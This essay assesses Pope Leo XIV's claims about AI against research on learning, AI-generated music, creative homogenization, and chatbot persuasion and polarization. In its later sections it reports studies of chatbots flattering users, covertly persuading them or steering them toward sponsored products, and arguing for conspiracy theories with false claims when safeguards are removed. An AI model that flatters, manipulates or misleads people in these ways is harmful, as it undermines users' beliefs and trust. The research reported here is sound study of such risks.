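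The longest record comes from Rismanchian and colleagues, who examined ten years of data from ALEKS, an online math platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students must solve by moving things on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. There was no detectable change among fifth graders.

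The study also examined placement tests, which colleges use to assign students to math courses. On supervised tests, students did not get faster at word problems relative to graph problems, so they had probably not just become quicker at math. Their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student with a 70% chance of a correct answer would drop to about 64%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were getting answers from AI.

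This is strong circumstantial evidence that AI has reduced what students learn, although Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI. The study times and the test results came from different groups of students. The 25% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of a 2% to 44% reduction. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform and has a commercial interest in students not bypassing its exercises. The study followed changes across the student population, so it can't show whether any individual's thinking got worse over the years.

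The best-known evidence that people lose an established skill comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes a study of colonoscopies at several medical centers, where doctors had begun using AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward. This is much closer to losing a skill than a student's failure to learn algebra is. But the study compared results before and after without random assignment, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed in the meantime.

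Leo's "in the long run" also suggests that the harm builds up. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* proposes that people who delegate thinking could become less able to do it themselves and so delegate more. This is plausible, but its one-time survey can't show a cycle. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found that the effects of AI did not vary significantly with the length of the studies. That counts slightly against a growing harm, although students had not had chatbots long enough for a ten-year trial.

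Leo's claim that relying on AI "can" weaken thinking is therefore reasonable if he means that people who rely on it may fail to develop skills. His warning that they will gradually lose skills they already have is still mostly a prediction, especially for adults who use chatbots in everyday life. He limits his concern to "naive and unquestioning" reliance, which fits the evidence well, since the harm appeared mainly among people who asked for answers and did little else with them.

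A direct test would assign some people to use AI freely for several years and others to do without it, then compare how well they reason unaided. It would be difficult to keep the second group from using AI. Even in sessions of about an hour, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway in an early trial run by Shen and Tamkin, and about a quarter still did so in another trial after stricter warnings.

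## Does AI-generated culture make people passive consumers of "unthought thoughts"?

People can hear an AI-generated song in a café or read an AI-generated story online without asking a chatbot for it, and sometimes without knowing that AI made it. Pope Leo XIV was referring to works like these when he wrote of "unthought thoughts".

By "unthought thoughts", a contradiction if taken literally, Leo seems to mean texts, songs or films that look like the expression of someone's thought, although nobody had the thought. In the Vatican's Italian text, such products are also *senza paternità, senza amore*, where *paternità* (literally "fatherhood") means authorship. The English version has "without ownership or love", which loses that meaning, since a company can own a song that has no author. Later in the message, the English text does translate *paternità* as "authorship" and mentions ownership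 separately. The French version has *pensées non réfléchies*, thoughts that someone hasn't reflected on, which is a milder criticism because a careless human writer could produce those too. Leo gives no source for "unthought thoughts".

Leo claims that generated works have no thought behind them, that they are displacing human creative work, and that they make audiences passive. Any of these claims could be true without the others. A song with no thought behind it could still inspire a listener to learn the guitar, and an AI-generated film that delighted its audience could still put a film crew out of work.

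### How much generated music do people play?

Deezer, a French streaming service, has tracked fully AI-generated songs since January 2025, when it introduced a tool to detect them. The figures below come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*; WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property; TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads* (2026); and Wendel's company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

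| Month | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new tracks | Share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – | – |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | 1–2% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

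*Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that AI tracks first passed half of Deezer's daily uploads in July 2026. Leo's claim that AI has "taken control" of production is close to the truth on Deezer if it refers to the number of new songs, but far from it if it refers to what people listen to.

People listen to even less of this music than the last column suggests, because most of the plays are fake. Fraudsters upload songs and have bots play them to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks comes to:

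1% to 3% of plays × 15% genuine = 0.15% to 0.45% of plays

That is between one play in 670 and one in 220. Most consumers of fully generated music on Deezer are therefore not people.

AI-generated music may have more human listeners on other services, because Deezer keeps tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer's figures also leave out songs that artists made partly with AI and any that its detector missed. They cover only music, so they don't show how much generated text or video people consume.

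Fake plays can reduce musicians' royalties even if their real audience doesn't shrink. WIPO explains that streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool. Suppose a service has €1 million to share among 100 million genuine plays, or 1 cent per play. If bots add 25 million plays that the service fails to detect, the rate falls to 0.8 cents and the real musicians lose €200,000. Deezer says it withholds royalties for the fraudulent plays it detects.

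Leo's fear that much of the creative industry could be "dismantled" goes well beyond fraud. Wendel cites a study for CISAC, an international body representing songwriters and other creators, which put nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. This is a forecast from an organization whose members stand to lose the money, and revenue "at risk" may not actually be lost. But Deezer's streaming figures could also miss a good deal of displacement, such as when a shop replaces its background music with generated tracks or an advertiser generates a jingle instead of hiring a composer.

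### Can listeners tell the difference?

In a November 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant identifying all three songs correctly, 12.5% of people would have passed by guessing at random, but only 3% did. Listeners may have expected AI music to sound worse than it does, or the human song may have sounded artificial.

The test also used only three songs, so it shows that AI can produce songs that fool most listeners, but not that listeners would do as badly with a random selection. Deezer licenses its detection tool to other companies, so it benefits if people believe they can't recognize AI music by ear.

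### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from AI, in an experiment that much of the later research builds on. Raters judged the individual stories written with AI's ideas to be more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

AI can improve individual stories while making them more alike, because raters judge each story individually. If a chatbot suggests a lonely lighthouse keeper to a hundred writers, each may write a better story than they would have alone. A reader will benefit from reading one of these stories but will be tired of the premise after twenty.

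To measure sameness, researchers usually have software convert each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare every pair of texts, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists, *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lists' lengths as geometric vectors. The score is close to 1 for two texts with the same meaning and much lower for two unrelated texts.

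Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled many experiments. AI alone was about as creative as people. People who worked with AI were more creative than people without it by 0.27 standard deviations (SD), but their ideas were less diverse by 0.86 SD, a large effect by Cohen's rule of thumb. The loss of diversity was about three times the gain in creativity, although the two scales measure different things and readers might care more about one than the other.

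Ideas that AI produces by itself are also more alike than people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found this in all five datasets it compared, with an average difference of 0.09 in cosine similarity (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). But the effect ranged from 0.38 SD to more than 5 SD, so its size must depend heavily on the task and how researchers set it. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's did.

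AI doesn't always improve individual work. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which people used the image generator Midjourney for help with a design task. Their designs were less original and less varied than those of people who used Google Image Search or had no help, and they often copied elements of the generated pictures. Psychologists call it design fixation when seeing an example unconsciously narrows what a person then imagines.

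Li and colleagues investigated where a human contribution makes the most difference. They had people and AI agents write stories in chains of six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A person or an AI agent did each step, working from the previous step's output. Some chains were all human, some were all AI, and others used people for only one kind of task. The study involved 333 people, and the chains produced 427 story versions.

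The all-AI stories were more creative but less diverse than the all-human ones. Adding a human planner to an AI chain made the stories more diverse without making them less creative, and the added variety lasted through all the later AI steps. Human revisers also added variety, but they made the stories less creative. Human writers and reviewers added much less variety than planners or revisers did. This fits the study's finding that people more often cut or substantially changed what they received, whereas AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on it, and so preserved unusual plans.

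These results don't show that AI writes better than good authors. In the human chains, strangers each did one step of a story, which is an awkward way to write, and the raters weren't experts. Each type of chain also produced only 21 to 24 complete sets of drafts and revisions.

Sameness may depend partly on how people set up the AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI varied personas reduced it, though part of the study had limited statistical power. But Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which collections of AI texts remained less varied than human ones even after researchers changed the prompts and settings to encourage variety. Newer models could do better or worse. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that each of these experiments applies to a particular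 system, so researchers need new data whenever the model changes.

Sameness was one of Leo's main themes when he addressed a group of artists on 2 October, though he did not mention it in the January paragraph. In *To the Artists participating in the Meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) warned that the great danger is "not only censorship but also homogenization". The experiments support that warning better than they support the phrase "unthought thoughts", because a collection of stories can be repetitive even if a person thought hard about each one.

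There is much less evidence on whether people become less creative once they lose access to AI. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that using AI may weaken people's creative work after it is taken away, and another suggesting that they may lose motivation. That would match the trials in which students and programmers did worse without the chatbot. But the cited studies concern people who make things with AI, and Leo's "passive consumers" may never have tried to make anything with it.

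### Does a work need someone who meant it?

Leo's objection to generated art would stand even if every generated story were original. He told the artists that there is an "ontological difference" between art and what a machine generates, "even before an aesthetic one". An ontological difference is one in what something is, rather than how it looks or sounds. A blind test can't refute this view, because two songs could sound identical even if only one came from someone with something to express.

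Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit and undersecretary of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education, develops the argument in Commonweal. He writes that a work of art carries "a biography, a desire, a wound", whereas a generated work "answers to no one, risks nothing, loses nothing". He also thinks art depends on effort. In his view, a line of verse comes from a poet's struggle with the limits of language, so a tool that removes the struggle also takes away the creativity.

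Everyday life offers some support for this view. Someone who received a moving letter of condolence would probably think less of it after learning that the sender had a chatbot write it and never read it. The same words would no longer show that the sender cared.

The opposing view is that people who prompt a model, choose among its results and edit them are authors too. Photographers once had to make a similar case. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his photographic portrait of Oscar Wilde, though a camera had formed the image, because he had arranged the pose, costume and light. Film directors also rely on others to carry out their ideas. *Magnifica Humanitas* praises *Schindler's List* as prophetic, alongside Beethoven's Ninth Symphony and Picasso's *Guernica*, and Steven Spielberg directed the film without writing its screenplay, composing its music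 or acting in it.

Spadaro could reply that the film has many authors, because the screenwriter, the composer and the actors all meant something by their work. By contrast, if someone types "a sad song about rain" and a model does the rest, hardly anything in the song comes from a person. This is a good reply to someone who claims to be the author of such a song, but it is less convincing against a musician who writes the lyrics, generates two hundred versions and spends a month cutting them together.

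Spadaro's own standard may also admit some generated works. He grants that artists have removed themselves from their work before, but says they always did so deliberately and at some risk, so that even the author's disappearance was a kind of signature. A person who publishes a generated novel under their own name also acts deliberately and risks ridicule. Leo complains of "anonymous products", but anonymity can't be the problem, since most Gregorian chant was written by unknown composers who meant it as prayer. His complaint about works *senza paternità* is more defensible, because it concerns works that have no author rather than works whose author is unknown.

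Authorship is probably a matter of degree that depends on how much of the work results from a person's choices. The experiment by Li and colleagues gives this some support, since a human plan measurably affected a story that AI then wrote and revised. The public seems to make a similar distinction. In Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favorite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45% thought it acceptable to use AI to produce, mix or master one.

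By this standard, Leo's description fits the bulk uploads on Deezer very well. Someone who generates thousands of songs for bots to play probably has not listened to most of them, let alone loved them.

Defenders of AI tools also argue that they turn consumers into makers, since a person who can't play an instrument can now produce the song they had in mind. Deezer's upload figures are weak evidence for this, because the company believes that the main purpose of the uploads is fraud. The story experiment offers better support, because people who only planned a story still enjoyed the work. Leo warns against "surrendering" the imagination to machines, which he compares to burying one's talents. An amateur who finally makes a song with AI's help could fairly answer that AI let them use a talent that had been buried.

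### What would passivity look like?

Complaints about passive audiences long predate generative AI. In the 1940s, the philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer accused the film and radio industries of turning people into passive consumers of standardized, human-made products. To support Leo's claim, researchers would have to show that AI-generated works make audiences more passive than comparable human works do.

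Researchers could look for passivity in whether listeners let a service choose their music more often, remember less of it, talk about it less with friends, and give up singing or playing themselves. An experiment could assign people to months of either generated or human music of similar quality, and tell half of each group where the music came from. That would separate the effect of the music from the effect of knowing that a machine made it. The studies above measured only the works, the people who made them, or whether listeners could tell which works were generated.

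The nearest thing to a measurement concerns listeners who don't know what they are hearing. In the November 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. If the two groups were alike, the smallest possible share of people who had an AI track without realizing it would be:

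74% + 57% − 100% = 31%

The groups may well differ, since people who have just switched services aren't typical users. A single track in a library of thousands is also weak evidence of how someone listens.

People can also be unaware that a song is AI-generated without being passive. A person who hears a song, likes it and saves it to a playlist has made a choice, even if they are wrong about who made it. Many listeners also have firm views about AI-generated music. Wendel reports that 41% of streaming users would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. The share who would listen to it at least once out of curiosity fell from 66% to 61% in a year.

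## Does reliance on AI deepen polarization or ease it?

In the official English text, Leo says that trusting AI as an omniscient friend "exacerbates" the harm done by feeds, and polarization is the last harm he lists. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, in private, and usually about something that person brought up. It doesn't show people a stream of infuriating posts, so it would have to divide them differently from a feed.

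### How a chatbot could divide people

Suppose two neighbors who disagree about immigration each ask a chatbot about it. If it agrees with both and gives each only the facts on their side, they could end up further apart without even talking to each other. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues whose title reports that sycophantic AI "increases attitude extremity and overconfidence".

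*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found the opposite asymmetry. In this experiment, researchers told an AI system to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations meant to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but attempts to make people more confident had no detectable effect. This may be because people who already feel sure of something have little room to become surer.

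Users can also slant a chatbot's answers through the questions they ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, a study done when chatbots that search for information were new, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, with either a web search engine or a chatbot. Every system drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. On a measure of how far people's queries leaned toward the view they already held, web searchers scored 1.5% and chatbot users 15% to 16%, whether or not the chatbot cited its sources.

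The slanted questions did not detectably change anyone's opinion, and the short essays people wrote afterward were no more one-sided. But chatbot users then agreed with new articles on their own side about 1.8 points more than with those on the other side, on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for web searchers.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot biased toward their own views, which made their queries even more slanted. People noticed when a chatbot was biased against their views, but they rated the one that favored their views as about as neutral as the balanced version. Leo warns about "unquestioning" users, and people are unlikely to question a slant they don't notice.

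A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can also slant its answer to a neutral question. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test with 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the midterm elections. Each person asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI models rated the political slant of the answers. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's political side by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

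A Democrat's and a Republican's answers would therefore be about 0.2 standard deviations further apart, or less than a fifth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale. ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. These preliminary results cover what the chatbot wrote, so they don't show that anyone's views changed.

The companies that make chatbots could also influence what millions of people read. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that LLMs changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But in *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed policy questions with one of six LLMs, and the models did not differ significantly in how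 they affected people's beliefs. Models may differ more in how well they argue a case than in how an ordinary discussion with them affects people.

If everyone used the same chatbot, the company's slant would push Democrats and Republicans in the same direction, which would not necessarily polarize them. It would divide them if they chose different companies' chatbots along party lines, as many Americans already do with cable news.

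Advertising gives companies another reason to steer people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or an LLM. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, and persuasion by the LLM nearly tripled how often people picked one of them. Political persuasion is different from selling books, but a chatbot that can influence a purchase without the user knowing could probably attempt it. A company that tuned its chatbot for engagement would be tempted instead to have it tell people they are right.

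### The case that AI moderates opinion

Several writers argued in 2026 that chatbots will ease polarization, the reverse of what Leo fears. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, attributes the argument to the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who published a simulation on the subject in March, and to the writers Dylan Matthews and Dan Williams. Kotran's own answer to the question in the title is "Definitely maybe".

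Social media rewards people for being noticed, so it favors those with something extreme to say. A chatbot company wants customers from both parties and has to worry about giving them bad information. Its models learn from much of the same text as its competitors' models, and they tend to repeat what experts think. If millions of people who used to get their facts from opposing partisans now get them from a few similar models, they may at least start to agree on the facts.

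People may also be more willing to change their minds in a private conversation with a chatbot than on X, where their followers would see them concede a point. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument if they thought it came from AI. In one of the experiments, they also felt less animosity toward the other side.

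Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, offers a less flattering explanation for this openness. Participants discussed questions, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner the researchers described as either a chatbot or a person. An LLM wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind. They would presumably also argue back less when a chatbot was wrong.

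The argument also depends on chatbots using good sources. Two news researchers wrote in *Politico* in September that leading chatbots cite partisan websites, giving voters "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). The economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) give a mixed answer in *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* They think AI could lead people to the facts but may, in certain cases, do more than answer questions.

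Even if AI does bring people together, Leo might not welcome the result. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, warns that it could also produce a new kind of groupthink, and Pope Francis had a similar worry in 2024. Such groupthink would resemble the "easy consensus" of the bubbles Leo describes, but without the outrage.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

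The best-known evidence that AI could ease polarization is an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which answered each person's own reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

GPT-4 could draw on years of published evidence about old theories, such as those about the moon landing. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the method on emerging theories about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Short conversations reduced belief in these theories too, and suggestive evidence indicated that the effect carried over to how people judged later events.

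The same technique can also promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an LLM argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of the four experiments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Argued against the theory | Argued for the theory |
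|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, but one added instruction reduced the harm by about two thirds while preserving almost all of the benefit. The instruction cut the share of clearly false claims in the arguments for conspiracies from 22.8% to 5.9%. Belief in the conspiracies still rose by 4.6 points, so a model can probably lead people toward a false conclusion with mostly true statements. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory.

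With the safeguards removed, people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had corrected them. They also found the misleading version's arguments better and its manner more collaborative. But after a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

### Persuasion, accuracy and polarization

These experiments show that AI can change people's minds, and newer ones show that it does so better than people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with people in Britain. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000.

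The AI models moved people about 13 points toward the assigned position on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the elite debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. The models were more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information and did so faster. When the researchers limited an AI model to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against AI.

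More claims made a conversation more persuasive, but the claims didn't have to be true. The total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt their conversation partner had lied (0.05). LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes a larger British study in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

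Neither persuasiveness nor accuracy determines whether a chatbot polarizes people. In the invented example below, Democrats and Republicans rate their support for a tax from 0 to 100, and a chatbot changes everyone's rating by 10 points.

| What the chatbot does | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Argues for the tax to everyone | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Agrees with each user | 80 | 20 | 60 |
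| Argues against each user | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in the last three rows, but the gap stays the same in one, grows by half in another and shrinks by half in the third. Each of these results could occur whether the chatbot's arguments were all true or all false. The table covers only opinions, not affective polarization.

Researchers usually assign the chatbot a position and measure how far people move toward it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Their results show that someone who controls a chatbot could use it to divide people or bring them together, but they don't show which happens when people use one for their own purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies behind the most persuasive models could gain power by deciding which positions those models argue for.

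### From the experiment to everyday life

The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the study that found the trade-off with accuracy, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

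People outside experiments also rarely agree to spend 15 minutes hearing an AI model argue for a policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a version that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary version. The third used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

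Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a question with only two possible answers, these were shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments assigning people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy.

This is reassuring about hidden propaganda, but less so about the friend in Leo's message. The covert chatbot argued against people's views on a single economic policy, whereas a sycophantic one would agree with them about everything they brought up. Even a 1-point shift could also decide a close election.

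Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, LLMs cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not transform campaigning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world.

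Both arguments are stronger for campaigns than for companies that run chatbots. A campaign has to find voters and get them to listen, but about a quarter of American adults already consult a chatbot every day. Many fewer ask about politics. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on the survey's wording, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. An effect that differed from one private conversation to the next would also be hard to detect.

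### How people feel about the other side

Only a few studies have measured hostility between political sides after people use AI. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2025 experiment in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot played a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The table compares the other versions with the one in which the chatbot played a fellow party member who agreed.

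| Chatbot's role | Change in affective polarization | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points | Less warmth toward own party |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points | More warmth toward other party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points | More warmth toward other party |

The average gap beforehand was 47.5 points. AI reduced people's hostility without detectably changing their own positions. The third result is doubtful because it disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. All the differences in affective polarization had faded by a second survey at least four weeks later.

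The chatbot that acted as an agreeable fellow partisan is the closest match to Leo's artificial friend, and it left people more polarized than the other versions did. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether this one made people more hostile than they would have been without any chatbot. Also, most real chatbots don't claim to belong to a party.

People can come to agree on policy without liking each other more. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's opinions but had weaker and less consistent effects on how they felt about political opponents.

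In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analyzed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their own side. But comments also became much less toxic and hostile.

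The shift toward the extremes was concentrated among less active users, whose writing showed more signs of AI help. Comments that seemed to be AI-assisted were also more likely to echo the post they answered, as we would expect if the AI were sycophantic. But Wang and colleagues could only estimate which comments were AI-assisted. They also measured political slant by comparing comments with speeches in Congress, so people whose views hadn't changed might have scored as more extreme because AI made them sound like politicians. Polite comments also don't prove that the people who posted them feel warmly toward anyone.

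If the study is right, AI made this forum more divided over policy but more civil. Since Leo worried more about outrage than about disagreement over policy, AI seems to have eased part of the problem he describes.

### What decides the direction

In the conspiracy experiments, the same model corrected people or misled them depending on its instructions. The company or campaign that deploys a chatbot usually writes those instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a short general warning gave some protection. Neither disclosure nor a warning addresses flattery, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone has no persuasive aim to disclose.

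How the company makes money may matter more. Kim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with the conversations that reduced polarization. A company that judged its chatbot by users' ratings would therefore tend to choose the version that left them more divided. A company that sold to schools or hospitals, which lose money or reputation when an answer is wrong, would have more reason to let its chatbot disagree with users.

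Leo's claim that reliance on AI makes polarization worse is still mostly untested. Chatbots slant their answers toward users' politics, but the slant was very small in the one measurement from real accounts. The direct evidence on hostility is mixed or mildly encouraging, and nearly all of it comes from the United States. No study has yet compared how people who rely on a chatbot for months and people who don't use one feel about their political opponents. The eight-week experiment came close, but it lacked a feeling thermometer, a version of the chatbot that took the user's side, and a group with no chatbot.

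## What does Leo XIV ask for, and would it work?

Pope Leo XIV wants people to keep using AI and social media, but under better conditions. He proposes an "alliance" with the technology, based on responsibility, cooperation and education. He writes the most about responsibility and explains what it means for each profession. The table lists his requests about feeds and reliance on AI.

| Group | What Leo asks |
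|---|---|
| Heads of platforms | Consider the common good as well as profit, with the care they would show their own children |
| AI developers | Be open about the design principles and moderation systems behind their models, so that users can give informed consent |
| Legislators and regulators | Protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots, and curb false or manipulative content |
| News organizations | Put accuracy ahead of attention, and clearly mark anything AI has generated or altered |
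| Schools | Teach media, information and AI literacy at every level |
| Users | Treat AI as a tool, and check its sources elsewhere |

Leo blames algorithms for outrage and division, but he never directly asks anyone to change how a feed ranks posts. He asks platform heads to act from better motives, and his requests to legislators concern chatbots and false content. He comes closest when he tells news organizations not to let algorithms designed to gain "a few extra seconds of attention" override their professional values. His encyclical is more specific, calling for independent checks and ways for users to seek redress.

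Cooperation is the vaguest pillar. Leo lists who should take part, from technology companies to artists, but not what they should do together. One obvious task is sharing data. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reports that in August 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was looking for outside experts to model how often people use the controls on their feeds. The Commission was already enforcing a law that depends on those controls, and the platforms hold the records of their use.

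Transparency from AI developers would probably help users less than better design. People in the sycophancy experiments liked being flattered, so telling them that a chatbot flatters might not put them off. In trials, changes to the chatbot itself have worked better, such as making a tutor give hints instead of answers, or instructing a chatbot to use only accurate claims in its arguments.

### Can platform heads afford a conscience?

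A critic could object that Leo's appeal to conscience ignores competition. People use Facebook less when it gives them a chronological feed, so if only Facebook switched all its users to one, rivals could gain the time those users no longer spend there and the advertising that goes with it. Shareholders might then replace a scrupulous chief executive with a less scrupulous one.

But a platform can make its feed less hostile without making it chronological, and the change may cost the company little. The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed average daily use by only seconds, and X chose to change how it counts replies in 2026. A well-meaning executive can make changes like these without losing to competitors. If a change would cost a company a lot, a law that binds its rivals too removes the disadvantage, and Leo appeals to legislators in the same part of the message.

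### Community Notes

X already uses bridging on a large scale, though not to rank its main feed. Its Community Notes program, launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users write short corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta modeled its own program on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out the formula that predicts how each person will rate each note. In words, it is:

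predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software uses only the ratings as input. It searches for the values of all these quantities that best reproduce those ratings, so it estimates people's viewpoints without asking how they vote in elections. X shows a note if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40 and marks it as unhelpful if the score is −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between need more ratings.

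The search also penalizes large values, which gives the method much of its bridging effect. The penalty is five times as heavy on leniency and helpfulness (0.15) as on viewpoint and slant (0.03). The software therefore attributes votes to viewpoint wherever it can, and a note's helpfulness score rises mainly with approval that viewpoint can't explain.

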